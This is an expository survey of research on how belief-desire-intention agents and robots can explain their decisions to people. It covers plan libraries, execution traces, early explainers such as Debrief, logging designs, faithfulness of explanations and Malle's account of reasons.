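# Explaining an autonomous agent's decisions to people: content, listeners and belief-desire-intention designs

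## What a goal-directed agent is and what people ask of it

An autonomous agent is a program, sometimes with a robot's body, that pursues goals over time and works out the steps without further instruction. People who live or work with such an agent ask why it did what it did, and researchers call its ability to answer them "explainable agency". Much of this research uses belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which explicitly represent their beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans the agent has committed to).

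*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes a typical occasion for such a question. A user asks a household robot to take the used cups from the kitchen table and load them into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, so the user expects it to start there. Instead, it drives to the dishwasher and opens the door, because the dishwasher was shut and the robot cannot open it while holding cups. The user sees only the detour, which looks much like a fault.

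*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) describes other cases, such as a self-driving car that takes an unfamiliar turn, or a military robot that drops a high-priority goal for another and whose commander wants a justification. The person who receives the explanation is called the explainee, or the listener. The listener can also be a program, although the literature review *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) found that almost all the work dealt with human users and very little with agents explaining themselves to other agents. *AgentSpeaX* (Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues) has since defined a pair of message types, AskWhy and TellWhy, that let one agent question another about its past actions.

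### One pass through a BDI agent

The BDI design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who in 1987 described practical reasoning as weighing conflicting considerations in light of what one believes and values. It involves deciding what state of affairs to bring about, and then deciding how. In most BDI programs, the agent decides how mainly by selecting from a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance, rather than by devising new ones. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) describes this plan library as the agent's know-how.

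Each plan has a trigger τ (the kind of event it responds to), a context condition γ (what the agent must believe for the plan to be available) and a body of steps β. Wang and colleagues write this as π = (τ, γ, β). The agent can adopt π when an event matches τ and the agent's current beliefs B make γ true (B ⊨ γ). A "belief" here is a database entry, such as *dishwasherDoor(closed)*, and the term does not imply that the agent has an inner life.

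The agent runs through the same cycle over and over. de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, survey the many variants, but the basic steps have hardly changed in thirty years, and the cup-loading robot can illustrate them:

1. An event arrives, in this case the user's request, and the robot updates its beliefs from its sensors. It now holds the belief that the dishwasher door is closed.
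2. The interpreter, the software that runs the agent's program, finds the plans whose trigger matches the event. These are the relevant plans.
3. It tests their context conditions against the beliefs. The plans that pass are the applicable ones.
4. One applicable plan becomes an intention.
5. The robot executes one step of an intention, and the cycle begins again.

A step can be an action or a subgoal. A subgoal counts as a new event, so on the next pass the interpreter finds a plan for it and puts that plan on top of the one that contains it. An intention is therefore a stack of plans, with the original goal at the bottom and the current activity at the top. The robot's plan for putting away a cup includes the subgoal of having the dishwasher open. The robot believes the door is closed, so the plan for opening it applies, and that plan starts with driving to the dishwasher. The stack and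 the belief base already contain everything the user needs to understand the detour.

People also explain each other's behavior in terms of beliefs and desires, which is much of the BDI design's appeal for explanation. But ordinary BDI programs leave some "why" questions without a good answer. De Silva and colleagues point out that in many BDI languages, the agent chooses among applicable plans arbitrarily or by their order in the program. If someone asks why the agent chose one plan over another, the true answer may be that the plan came first in the program.

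Goals can also be missing from the program. Bordini and colleagues observe that programmers often write plans that react directly to a change in beliefs, such as a plan that sends a robot to its charging station when the battery runs low. The designer wants to keep the charge above some threshold, but the program does not contain that goal, so the resulting intention has no goal attached. An explainer that searches the running program for the goal behind the trip will not find one. Bordini and colleagues propose a plan model in which every plan serves an explicit goal and contains its own reactive rules. They propose it mainly for reasons of good programming, but it would also help an explainer.

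### Three ways to get coffee

Researchers draw an agent's plans as a goal-plan tree to reason about what it could have done. The root is a goal, the branches divide it into subgoals, and the leaves are actions, each with pre-conditions that must hold before it and post-conditions that hold after it. Some goal nodes require the agent to complete all of their children, and others require it to choose one.

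Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, divides these further. When the agent must do all the children, it does them in any order (*all*) or in a fixed order (*seq*). When it must pick one, it chooses freely (*one*), takes the first child in a set order whose condition holds (*sone*), or has only one child available because the conditions exclude one another (*xone*). These distinctions affect what counts as a reason. If the options exclude one another, naming the condition that held rules out the rest, but an open choice leaves the listener wondering about the other options.

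The standard example comes from *Why Bad Coffee?* by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues. Jo, an academic visiting colleagues at another university, needs coffee. He has three options, each a sequence of steps.

| Option | Available if | Steps | Quality | Cost | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | a staff card is available | get a staff card, go to the kitchen, get coffee | bad | none | from Jo's starting point to the kitchen |
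| Ann's office | Ann is in | go to the office, get a pod, get coffee | good | none | from Jo's starting point to the office |
| Shop | Jo has money | go to the shop, pay, get coffee | very good | high | from Jo's starting point to the shop |

If Jo chooses the kitchen, he can use his own staff card or, if a colleague is around, borrow one. Above all, he prefers coffee to what Winikoff and colleagues call the "coffee-like substance" in the kitchen. After that, he would rather save money and not walk far. He therefore prefers both the office and the shop to the kitchen, but his choice between those two depends on the situation, for example on how much money he has and where he is.

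If Ann is out, and Jo has money and could get a staff card, he goes to the shop. A full explanation of that choice has to include the money, Ann's absence and his low opinion of the kitchen machine. The case is more awkward if Ann is in when Jo sets off for her office but has left for a meeting by the time he arrives. The condition for choosing the office held when he chose it, but getting a pod requires Ann to be there at that moment, so the action fails. Because the steps form a sequence, the whole office option fails too. The agent then goes back up the tree to the nearest choice point and tries another option. Jo ends up getting the same coffee from the shop, but the explanation is different.

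An explainer cannot distinguish these two trips using the tree alone. It also needs a trace, the time-ordered record of what the agent believed, decided and did. Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* prints part of a trace from a domestic robot whose owner has asked for a beer. Cycle 3 contains the owner's request and the new goal. In cycle 4 the robot selects a plan and moves towards the fridge. In cycle 8 it gains the belief that it is at the fridge, loses the belief that there is beer inside, selects a different plan and orders five beers. Researchers disagree about how much a trace must contain. Winikoff's trace contains only the sequence of actions, which he combines with information about which conditions held. The trace in *AgentSpeaX* also includes the beliefs and available plans at each moment.

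### Four things an explaining agent must be able to do

Langley and colleagues consider an agent that receives instructions, carries them out with little or no interaction, and afterwards answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. They argue that such an agent needs four abilities.

The agent must be able to explain the decisions it made while planning, including which alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it preferred one. For Jo this means listing the three sources of coffee with their expected quality and price. The agent must also be able to report what it did at whatever level of detail the listener wants, whether that is "I got coffee from the shop" or an account of the walk, the payment and the cup. It must be able to connect those actions to its goals, plans and inferences.

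Langley and colleagues say the agent must be able to explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted, as when Ann turned out to have left. On request, it should also propose courses of action that look better in hindsight and discuss what it would have done in other circumstances. It must communicate all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar, whatever formalism it uses internally.

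In 2017 Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met all four requirements. They also warned that an agent could meet all four and still explain itself badly, so the quality of its answers needs separate testing.

A BDI agent's program already contains beliefs and goals, which makes it easier to explain the agent's decisions in familiar concepts. Explaining alternatives is harder. Langley and colleagues assume an agent that generates its own plans by searching through possibilities, whereas a BDI agent usually selects from a library and can discuss only the alternatives a programmer wrote. The coffee agent cannot explain why it did not bring a thermos from home, because its programmer did not include that option. A plan consisting of a trigger, a context condition and a body also contains no expectations about quality or cost, so Winikoff and colleagues had to add those to the coffee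 tree as annotations.

### Why a course of action is harder to explain than a classification

Langley and colleagues think that explaining extended activity afterwards is much harder than explaining individual choices as they arise, as a recommender system might. The examples above support this. The robot makes its first move because it later has to put cups into an open dishwasher, and Jo takes the second walk because something went wrong earlier. An explainer has to look beyond the moment of action to find either reason, but it will overwhelm the listener if it reports the whole history.

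*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes explaining a classifier from explaining an agent. A classifier maps one input to one output, y = f(x), and an explanation concerns that single mapping. An agent's run is a trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), where sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, aₜ is the action it takes and oₜ is what it observes in return. Success or failure depends on the whole trajectory, and an early mistake can cause problems many steps later.

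They then tried both kinds of explanation in practice. On an ordinary classification task, feature attribution (methods that score how much each part of the input contributed to the output) gave stable rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.86. On two benchmarks for agents run by language models, attribution could still show which broad traits of a run, such as recovery from errors, were associated with success overall, but it could not reliably find what had gone wrong in a particular failed run. A language model could do this by checking each run's trace against a list of behavioural rules. It found, for example, that losing track of the current state was 2.7 times more prevalent in failed runs. This is decent evidence that answering questions about a run requires its trace, but weak evidence against attribution in general, because attribution over such broad traits was unlikely to identify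 a specific step.

Explaining a trained classifier usually means showing which features of an input drove a single output, whereas explaining an agent means giving the goals, beliefs and earlier events that led it to take an action during a longer task.

### Warranted trust and faithful explanations

Researchers often justify work on explanation by saying that it will increase trust, but more trust is good only if the agent deserves it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust as believing that an AI system will keep to some "contract", such as loading the cups without breaking them, and accepting the risk that it will not. The system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract. A person's trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it.

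This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, secretly make the system worse, and measure trust again. If a user trusts the kitchen robot because of its pleasant voice, damage to its gripper won't change her trust, which was unwarranted even if the robot was excellent before the damage. Trust is warranted when it matches the agent's reliability because that reliability produced it. Trust that matches for some other reason is only appropriate, a distinction that *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also draws. Too much trust leads people to misuse a system and too little leads them to neglect it, so an explanation succeeds when it makes someone rightly distrust a bad agent.

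An explanation can warrant trust in this way only if it is faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn researchers not to confuse faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a text classifier that displays the words it supposedly relied on. The display highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to rely on the nicer-looking displays and would make better decisions, although no display had anything to do with how the classifier worked. Better decisions by users therefore do not show that an explanation is faithful. Asking listeners whether it seems faithful does not help either, since people who could tell would already understand the system.

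Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that perfectly faithful explanations of neural models will ever exist, and would rather measure degrees of faithfulness. BDI agents seem easier to explain faithfully, because the beliefs and plans an explanation cites are the same ones the interpreter used to choose the action. But Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other, and this applies to BDI agents too. An explainer that uses only the plan library, without the details of the run, can give the wrong reason when the same plan has run several times for different reasons. This is why Winikoff and colleagues build the explanations in *AgentSpeaX* from time-stamped records of the plans the agent executed.

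A BDI agent's explanation is also faithful only for decisions made within the BDI program. The design in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the executive decisions to a BDI agent and restricts machine learning to narrower functions such as classifying images. A kitchen robot built this way could truthfully answer that it went to the dishwasher because it believed the door was closed. Explaining why its vision system reported a closed door would again mean explaining a classifier.

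## What the agent must represent and remember

An agent can explain a decision only with information that its program represents and that it kept from the run, so its designers determine what it can explain before anyone asks a question. Researchers encountered this problem early with agents for military training, where trainees want to know why a simulated pilot or platoon acted as it did, and instructors need to check that it acted for the right reason. *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a simulated rifleman whose program fails to check the rules of engagement before he fires. An observer would have to watch run after run until the rifleman fired when the rules forbade it, but someone who could question him about a single shot could find the error immediately.

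### Two early explainers

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, software that let a simulated fighter pilot explain itself after a mission. In the paper's example, the pilot flies a patrol, picks up an unknown aircraft on radar, learns from a surveillance plane that it is hostile, and destroys it with a missile. The user then selects a line of the mission summary, such as the one saying that the pilot started using its weapons, and asks why.

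The pilot ran on Soar, a problem-solving system that describes a situation as a set of attributes with values and chooses which step to take next. Some earlier explainers had simply printed the rules that fired, but Johnson points out that such printouts contain too many details of the implementation. A typical mission fired over 6,000 rules. Debrief instead stored the decisions that a designer had marked as explainable, together with the attribute values that had changed since the last one, which took several hundred memory entries. When the user asked about a decision, Debrief worked out the reasons by experiment:

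1. It rebuilt the situation in which the pilot had made the decision.
2. It ran the pilot's decision program on this copy, disconnected from the simulator, and checked that the program made the same choice.
3. It removed one attribute and ran the program again. If the choice changed, that attribute was a reason.
4. If the attribute was a complex object, such as the enemy aircraft, it repeated the test on each of the object's properties.

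Debrief needed seven of these altered runs to explain the decision to use weapons. Two showed that the enemy aircraft mattered, and five identified the relevant facts about it, such as that it was hostile and that the rules of engagement allowed an attack. The altered runs also showed that the pilot might otherwise have flown closer. US Naval Reserve pilots who tried the system found the explanations very helpful for checking the agent's behaviour, although Johnson gives no figures. They often wanted to ask why the agent believed what it had just told them, so Johnson added questions about beliefs.

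Johnson admits that Debrief can miss a reason when that reason is the absence of something. If the pilot fired because no friendly aircraft was nearby, there may be no attribute to remove, unless the programmer stored an explicit value such as "unknown". Removing one attribute at a time would also miss reasons that duplicate each other. Suppose a simulated firefighter searches a basement both because his commander ordered it and because he heard a voice. He would still go if either reason were removed, so the test would find that neither mattered. A record of the plan he was carrying out could show which of them did.

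Ten years later, van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*, described an explainer for Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game in which the user commands about 120 simulated soldiers. The game logged shots and changes to units and tasks, producing thousands or tens of thousands of records per mission. During the replay, the user could click on a soldier and choose one of five questions about the soldier's platoon, covering its mission, mission status, organisation, casualties and ammunition.

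Later writers slightly understate what this system could do when they describe it as reporting only physical state. It could also answer that a platoon was clearing a building, that this meant securing the perimeter and then assaulting, and that the assault had not started yet. Langley and colleagues wrongly credit it with handling counterfactual questions, since van Lent and colleagues say that, unlike Debrief, it ran no "what if" simulations.

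The system could not tell a trainee why the platoon had to secure the perimeter first, because the programmers had written the order of the steps into the task without representing its purpose. Core and colleagues make the same point about a team that throws a grenade into a room before entering it. If the program is a fixed procedure in which the throw comes before the entry, an explainer cannot work out why the team threw the grenade. More thorough logging would not help in either case, because the program does not contain the reason for the order.

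van Lent and colleagues considered two remedies. Programmers could write down the purpose of every task, but they would have to do so again whenever they added or changed one. Alternatively, the agent could plan its behaviour from the principles behind the tactics, so that retracing its planning would answer the deeper "why" questions. They preferred the second but had not built it.

Even the limited explainer exposed behaviour that departed from Army doctrine when early versions answered questions about squads and smaller teams. The developers removed those questions partly for this reason.

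### What an explaining agent needs

Langley and colleagues, who regard these two systems as the most relevant precedents, argue that an explaining agent needs three things. It must represent content that supports explanation, including familiar terms for states and activities, the choices it faced and the criteria it used. It also needs an episodic memory, a record of particular past events, which should cover the options it considered, what happened when it acted, and any surprises that made it change its plan. Finally, it needs a way to find the part of that memory that answers a given question, and it may have to ask the person what they meant.

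Harbers and colleagues worked on the same problem for BDI agents. As Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey (2024), in *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)*, recount, they had agents log any decision that might need explaining, so that the same rule that adopts a goal also writes the goal and the time to a log. This approach places four requirements on the agent:

- **Explicit concepts.** The program must represent beliefs, goals and plans as separate items that an explainer can refer to.
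- **An explicit account of how they yield actions.** An explainer must be able to find out why one goal or plan took priority over another.
- **Introspection.** The agent must have access to its own states and processes. It only needs this access for explaining, and does not have to use it when deciding what to do.
- **Memory.** It must keep this information, because people usually ask later.

These requirements help show what the early systems lacked. By design, Soar prevents a program from inspecting its own rules, so Debrief had to use experiments instead. Full Spectrum Command had a good memory and named its tasks explicitly, but it did not represent why one task came before another.

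### How the order of rules can hide a reason

A BDI program can easily have explicit concepts without an explicit account of how they lead to actions. For example, a simulated firefighter normally saves victims before putting out the fire. If there is a danger of explosion, he puts out the fire first, because an explosion would create many more victims. A programmer can write this as three plans with the same trigger, the goal of handling the incident. The interpreter takes the first plan whose context condition holds. The right-hand column contains the same three plans in a different order.

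| Position | Intended order | Changed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If explosion danger, extinguish the fire | If fire, extinguish the fire |
| 2 | If victim, save the victim | If victim, save the victim |
| 3 | If fire, extinguish the fire | If explosion danger, extinguish the fire |

The two programs contain the same goals, beliefs and plans, but they behave differently:

| The firefighter believes there is | Intended order | Changed order |
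|---|---|---|
| a victim and explosion danger | extinguishes the fire | saves the victim, wrongly |
| a victim and a fire | saves the victim | extinguishes the fire, wrongly |
| a victim, a fire and explosion danger | extinguishes the fire because of the danger | extinguishes the fire because there is a fire |

In the intended program, an explainer can say that the firefighter put out the fire because he wanted to handle the incident and believed there was a danger of explosion. It cannot explain well why he did not save the victim first, because the priority of explosion danger over victims exists only as the position of a line in a file. In the last row of the table, both programs choose the right action, and only the explanation shows that the second one ignored the danger.

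The programmer could write the priorities as ordinary conditional code instead:

```
if explosion_danger:
    extinguish_fire()
    if victim: save_victim()
else:
    if victim: save_victim()
    if fire: extinguish_fire()
```

The priority is now explicit in the program, and the branch that ran is the rule that decided the action. An explainer can report that the firefighter puts out the fire first when there is a danger of explosion. But the program no longer represents the goal of handling the incident, and nothing marks "victim" as one of the agent's beliefs rather than an ordinary variable. The programmer has to document the goals and beliefs elsewhere.

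Either version is enough to produce the behaviour, so programmers seldom write both, but an explanation needs the concepts from the first and the priorities from the second. Programmers can log whichever half the programming language makes explicit and write out the other half by hand, for example by adding a statement that explosion danger outranks saving a victim.

### Where to keep the log

Designers then have to decide which part of the software records the decisions. The simplest solution is to add steps to the agent's own program that store what it has done as beliefs. These steps can interfere with the agent's work when something interrupts it.

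Suppose the firefighter records each action after finishing it. He puts water on the fire, sees a victim and starts the rescue before recording that the fire is out. When he returns to his original plan, he believes the fire is still burning and tries to extinguish it again, and the later steps of the plan may fail. If he instead records each action before doing it, an interruption leaves him believing that he put out a fire he never reached, and the next step fails because it depends on the fire being out. Some agent languages prevent both errors by letting the programmer join an action and its record into one unit that the interpreter will not interrupt.

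A separate explanation module doesn't require changes to the agent's program, but a programmer may later change how the agent decides and forget to update the module, which then gives reasons that no longer apply. Core and colleagues faced this problem when they built an explainer that could connect to different simulators. If a simulator stored the goals, preconditions and effects of each behaviour, they could import these automatically, and the explanations would reflect any changes to them.

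If behaviours were written as rules, someone first had to label the rules, because a condition might be a real precondition (the soldier has ammunition), a reason to stop (a friend is in the line of fire) or just bookkeeping. If a behaviour was written as ordinary procedural code, someone had to write a second description by hand and update it whenever the code changed.

Logging decisions in the interpreter avoids much of this trouble. The interpreter selects the plans, so it can record each decision when it is made. The agent's programmer has nothing extra to maintain, but someone has to modify the interpreter of each agent language.

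Even a perfect log can lead to a misleading answer after an interruption. Suppose the firefighter goes to the house to put out the fire, sees a victim on arrival and carries her out. If someone then asks why he went to the house, the answer "to extinguish the fire" is true, but it suggests that he never saw the victim. A better answer would add that he changed his goal when he got there and that the trip also served the new goal. To give that answer, the explainer needs a record of which plan each action belonged to and when the agent switched plans.

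### The "why did you do that?" button

Koeman, Dennis and colleagues put the logging into the interpreter for Gwendolen, a BDI language also used for robots whose decisions researchers want to verify mathematically (*The "Why did you do that?" Button*). Storing the agent's complete state at every step would slow it down, so the interpreter records only key events, such as gaining a belief or selecting a plan, and the software reconstructs the rest.

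An agent often has several intentions and works on them in turn. A robot may choose a plan for lifting some rubble, then choose a plan for a different task before it lifts the rubble. If the explainer looked for the last plan the robot had chosen, it would sometimes find the wrong one. Koeman and colleagues therefore give each intention an ID number, and the explainer looks only at earlier events with the same number.

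When a user asks why the robot lifted the rubble, the explainer finds the most recent plan in that intention that contained the action. It then gives the trigger and context condition that led the robot to select the plan. The answer stops there by default, but the user can click on a belief in it, such as the robot being at position (5, 5), and ask why the robot believed it. Repeating the question can lead back to something the robot perceived or to a belief or goal it started with. A dictionary written for each application translates the program's internal terms into English.

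The button supports only "why" questions, not yet "why not" questions. It also has the firefighter's problem, because Gwendolen by default takes the first applicable plan in program order. The explainer can report that the plan's condition held, but not why the agent chose it over other plans that may also have been applicable.

Koeman and colleagues also leave out whether the earlier steps of a plan succeeded, because they think end users would not consider this part of an explanation. That seems reasonable when a robot's plan is going well, but less so when an earlier failure explains its next action. Their evidence so far is informal. The developers of a program for an aircraft that inspects oil rigs and wind farms said the explanations would be useful to their users, but the users have not yet judged them.

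### Explaining a run instead of a tree

Winikoff and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show why an explainer cannot always rely on the goal-plan tree. The robot checks one location after another for garbage. If it believes there is no garbage at its current location, it moves to the next one and adopts the goal of checking locations again. If it believes there is garbage, it picks the garbage up and takes it to a bin.

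The first plan contains the goal it serves, so a tree drawn from the plan library would never end. The robot also repeats actions many times, and the tree cannot show which occasion a question is about.

AgentSpeaX therefore works from plan instances. Each time the agent adopts a plan, the trace records the time, the trigger, the context condition and the body with the actual values filled in. Every explanatory factor also has a time, t. A desire is written D:(G, t), where G is a goal, and a belief is written B:(C, t), where C is a condition. A valuing, written V:(P₁ < P₂, t), means that the agent preferred plan P₂ to plan P₁ at time t.

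In the worked example, the robot moves to the next location at time 1 and picks up garbage at time 2. If someone asks why it picked up the garbage, the explainer returns these factors, among others:

- At time 1, the robot believed there was no garbage at its location.
- At time 2, it believed there was garbage at its location.
- At time 2, the plan for moving on was not available, because its condition did not hold.
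- At time 2, it had the goals of taking the garbage and carrying it to the bin.

If the explainer dropped the times, the first two beliefs would contradict each other. The list is still rather raw, and choosing which of these factors to tell a listener is a separate problem.

The method assumes that each action or other step appears in only one plan instance. If a step appears in more than one, the programmer has to give each occurrence a different name. For example, if a firefighter goes to the house in one plan to extinguish the fire and in another to save a victim, going to the house needs two names. The explainer uses preconditions and effects only where someone has written them down, which is uncommon in ordinary programs of this kind. It also follows only simple inferences, such as the rule that a room containing debris is dirty.

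Winikoff and colleagues argue that under these assumptions an explanation may contain too much or too little but never anything false. This is a reasonable trade for an explainer meant to be faithful, though it depends on programmers keeping the names distinct.

Jason, the BDI language used with AgentSpeaX, also selects the first applicable plan in order. When the agent selects a later plan, AgentSpeaX can explain that the conditions of the earlier plans did not hold. The firefighter in the intended program selects the first plan, so there are no earlier plans to rule out. AgentSpeaX would cite the goal of handling the incident and the belief about explosion danger. It could not add that the danger took priority over the victim unless the programmer had supplied that preference separately.

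AgentSpeaX does not yet properly handle plans that respond directly to a change in beliefs, such as the one that sends a robot to its charging station. To explain that trip faithfully, the trace would have to link the robot's belief that its battery is low to the earlier actions that drained it. AgentSpeaX also does not yet cover probabilistic actions or many of Jason's built-in operations.

Existing tools can log an agent's execution without changes to its plans. In *The Secret Life of Traces*, which also reviews research on execution traces, Winikoff and colleagues credit these tools to Ancona, Daoui and colleagues. In 2026 there was still no automatic way to convert the logged traces into the explainer's format, so Winikoff and colleagues converted the cleaning robot's trace by hand.

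### Making every decision leave a record

Both of these systems add explanation to an existing agent language. Rodriguez and colleagues would rather have programmers build agents in such a way that every decision leaves a record. They propose a design pattern, which is a standard solution that programmers adapt to their own case, and call it TriQPAN after its five steps:

1. **Trigger.** An event starts the decision, for example the activation of a goal.
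2. **Query.** The agent looks up the beliefs and other information it needs.
3. **Process.** It uses this information to select what to do.
4. **Action.** It carries out the selection, which may be a movement or just a change to its beliefs.
5. **Notify.** It announces what has changed and issues a record of the whole decision, including the trigger, the information it looked up and the criteria it applied.

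The announcement at the end of one decision can trigger the next, so adopting a goal leads to activating it and then to selecting a plan. A decision can depend only on its trigger and the information the agent looked up for it, so anyone can rerun it from the record and check that it produces the same action. Debrief also had to rebuild a past situation, but it did so to discover the agent's reasons, which this record already contains.

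Rodriguez and colleagues built the pattern into SARL, another agent language, and tried it on the coffee example. When they asked why the agent had chosen the kitchen, it answered that the kitchen had a rating of 30% and the office and the shop 0% each. They admit that this is obscure, but the record contains the calculation behind it. The rating multiplies a score for quality, a score for cost, and a 1 or 0 for whether the option is available:

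- Kitchen: 0.3 (bad coffee) × 1 (no cost) × 1 (a staff card is available) = 0.3
- Office: 0.5 (good coffee) × 1 (no cost) × 0 (Ann is out) = 0

If Ann had been in, the office would have scored 0.5 and won. Scoring the places is much better than a hidden order of plans, because an explainer can use a preference that the program stores as a number. But the program doesn't include a reason why good coffee is worth 0.5 and bad coffee 0.3. The record also lists the distance to each place, but the formula doesn't use it, so an explainer that mentioned distance would be giving a false reason.

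The recorded criterion, "highest applicability", also cannot break ties. Very good coffee scores 1 and a high cost scores 0.5, so if the same formula applies to the shop, the shop and the office would both score 0.5 whenever both were available.

Because SARL sends all these records to a database, users can also ask about patterns over a whole run, such as which places the agent visited and in what order, or how often it fetched coffee within ten minutes of starting work. They can also leave a question running. In a second test, a search drone continuously reported where it was going and why. It went to the closest object first and returned to base when its battery was low. AgentSpeaX does not yet handle this kind of reactive behaviour.

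But the programmer wrote the drone's stated reason, recharging on a low battery, as text next to the line of code that sets the destination. If someone changed the code but not the text, the drone would give a false reason. Separate explanation modules can become outdated in the same way. Rerunning the decision would reveal a wrong action but not a wrong description of the reason.

In 2024, the SARL version could explain why the agent had preferred one plan to another, but not yet why it had preferred one goal to another.

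*Explainable Agents (XAg) by Design* (Rodriguez and Thangarajah, 2024) discusses further problems that better storage does not solve. A record may contain a temperature without its unit, or a label such as "high" without indicating who considers it high. The reason for a decision may also lie in a long series of earlier decisions that seem unconnected, and a database can contain them all without showing how they relate.

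### Asking why the agent can't do something

The systems since Debrief explain what an agent has done or is doing. A safety inspector may be more interested in what the agent would refuse to do. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, written in 2022 and posted in 2026, proposes a design for answering both kinds of question. A BDI agent and an explainer form a "central executive". All information in the robot passes through it, except that other components may exchange messages directly if the central executive receives the same information at the same time.

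The example is a wheeled rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste and takes readings at fixed waypoints. On its way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to Waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the explainer can draw on the sensor data, the belief about the obstacle and the change of plan. It can also show a picture of what the rover took for an obstacle, so that the operator can judge whether there was one. This is useful because a BDI trace alone cannot show that a belief was wrong.

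An inspector might also ask, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?", where X is too close to a drum of waste. The rover has never tried to go there, so its trace contains no answer. The explainer instead sends the instruction to the agent as a dry run, in which the agent looks for a plan and tests whether it could carry it out, but does not move. When the test fails, the explainer reports the failed condition, in this case the minimum distance from a drum. Developers could also run such tests in simulation before they connect the agent to a real rover.

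Nobody had implemented the design when it was described, and ordinary BDI interpreters would need changes to support it. They would have to test an instruction on request without affecting the agent's real beliefs and intentions. Debrief dealt with a similar risk by disconnecting its copy of the pilot from the simulator.

A dry run also tests only one instruction in one situation. It can show that the rover would refuse to approach a particular drum now, but not that it would always refuse. To show that it always would, the paper recommends model checking, which examines every possible run of the agent's program.

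A dry run may be less reliable when it shows that the rover can go. A BDI agent usually chooses a plan for each subgoal only when it reaches that subgoal, and its beliefs may have changed by then. For example, a dry run at Waypoint A could show that the way to Waypoint B is clear because the rover is not yet close enough to detect the obstacle.

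## The reasons behind a single action

The log of a long run can contain hundreds of entries from before an action, but a user who asks "why did you do X?" wants only the few that were reasons for it. To decide what counts as a reason, researchers on BDI agents have mostly used the work of Bertram Malle, a psychologist who studies how people explain behaviour to one another.

### What people count as a reason

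Malle (2000), in *F.EX*, a manual for classifying everyday explanations, starts from whether the explainer considers the behaviour intentional. If Anne yawns in a lecture because she slept too little, her lack of sleep is only a cause, since she didn't yawn for a purpose. If she waters her plants because she wants them to thrive, that wish is her reason, because she had it in mind when she decided to act. To test whether an explanation gives a reason, Malle adds "and that was her reason for choosing to" do it. The addition makes sense for watering the plants but not for getting a stomach ache after too many cherries, because people don't choose to have one.

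A reason can be a desire, a belief or a valuing. A desire is for something that is not yet the case, such as getting to know a colleague, and it can be fulfilled. A belief is something the person takes to be true, but it can be false. A valuing is a liking, a dislike or a similar attitude, such as enjoying skiing. It is neither true nor false, and it cannot be fulfilled.

People also explain intentional actions by factors that were not the agent's reasons. Knobe and Malle give the example of Jessie, a mother who punishes her son. She may well have thought that he broke the window and that she should therefore punish him. Her tyrannical character may also have led her to punish him, but she certainly did not think that she was a tyrant and should therefore do it. Malle calls such a background factor part of the causal history of a reason. He also distinguishes enabling factors, which explain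 how someone managed to do something. For example, drinking a lot of coffee explains how Phoebe got all her work done, but not why she wanted to do it.

These distinctions exclude some answers that are true but useless. A simulated firefighter built by Harbers and colleagues could answer every question with "because my programmer designed me this way", but they prefer the answer that he went to the fire truck to fetch an explosion meter. The programmer's design is causal history, and so is the order of the plans in a program file. A developer looking for a fault may need this information, but an explainer should not present it to a user as something the agent considered.

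According to Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, people assume that someone who acts intentionally wants an outcome, believes that the action leads to it, and so intends to do the action. A BDI plan includes the goal and the action, but usually not the belief that connects them. The plan's context condition is not a belief that the plan will work. If an agent goes to the shop to get coffee, the programmer believed that the trip leads to coffee and wrote the plan accordingly. So if someone asks the agent why it thought the trip would help, it has no belief of its own to cite.

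### Should a machine say that it wanted something?

Winikoff and colleagues argue that agents should explain themselves with beliefs, desires and valuings because people already know these concepts and use them to explain what robots do. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports a similar argument by de Graaf and Malle that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. Harbers and colleagues add that an observer can make sense of an agent that merely behaves as if it had goals, but an agent that generates its own explanations must reason with actual goals and beliefs.

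One objection is that this vocabulary encourages people to credit the machine with a mind. Malle and colleagues lend the objection some support by pointing out that an explanation by reasons stops making sense if the agent was unaware of them. It is odd to say that Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint, but that she had no idea he had helped. A listener who accepts "I preferred the better coffee" as a reason may therefore assume that something was aware of the preference, when the program only stores a ranking. That could do practical harm, because someone who hears that a robot "wanted" to keep the cups safe may expect it to be careful with a vase, which its program doesn't cover.

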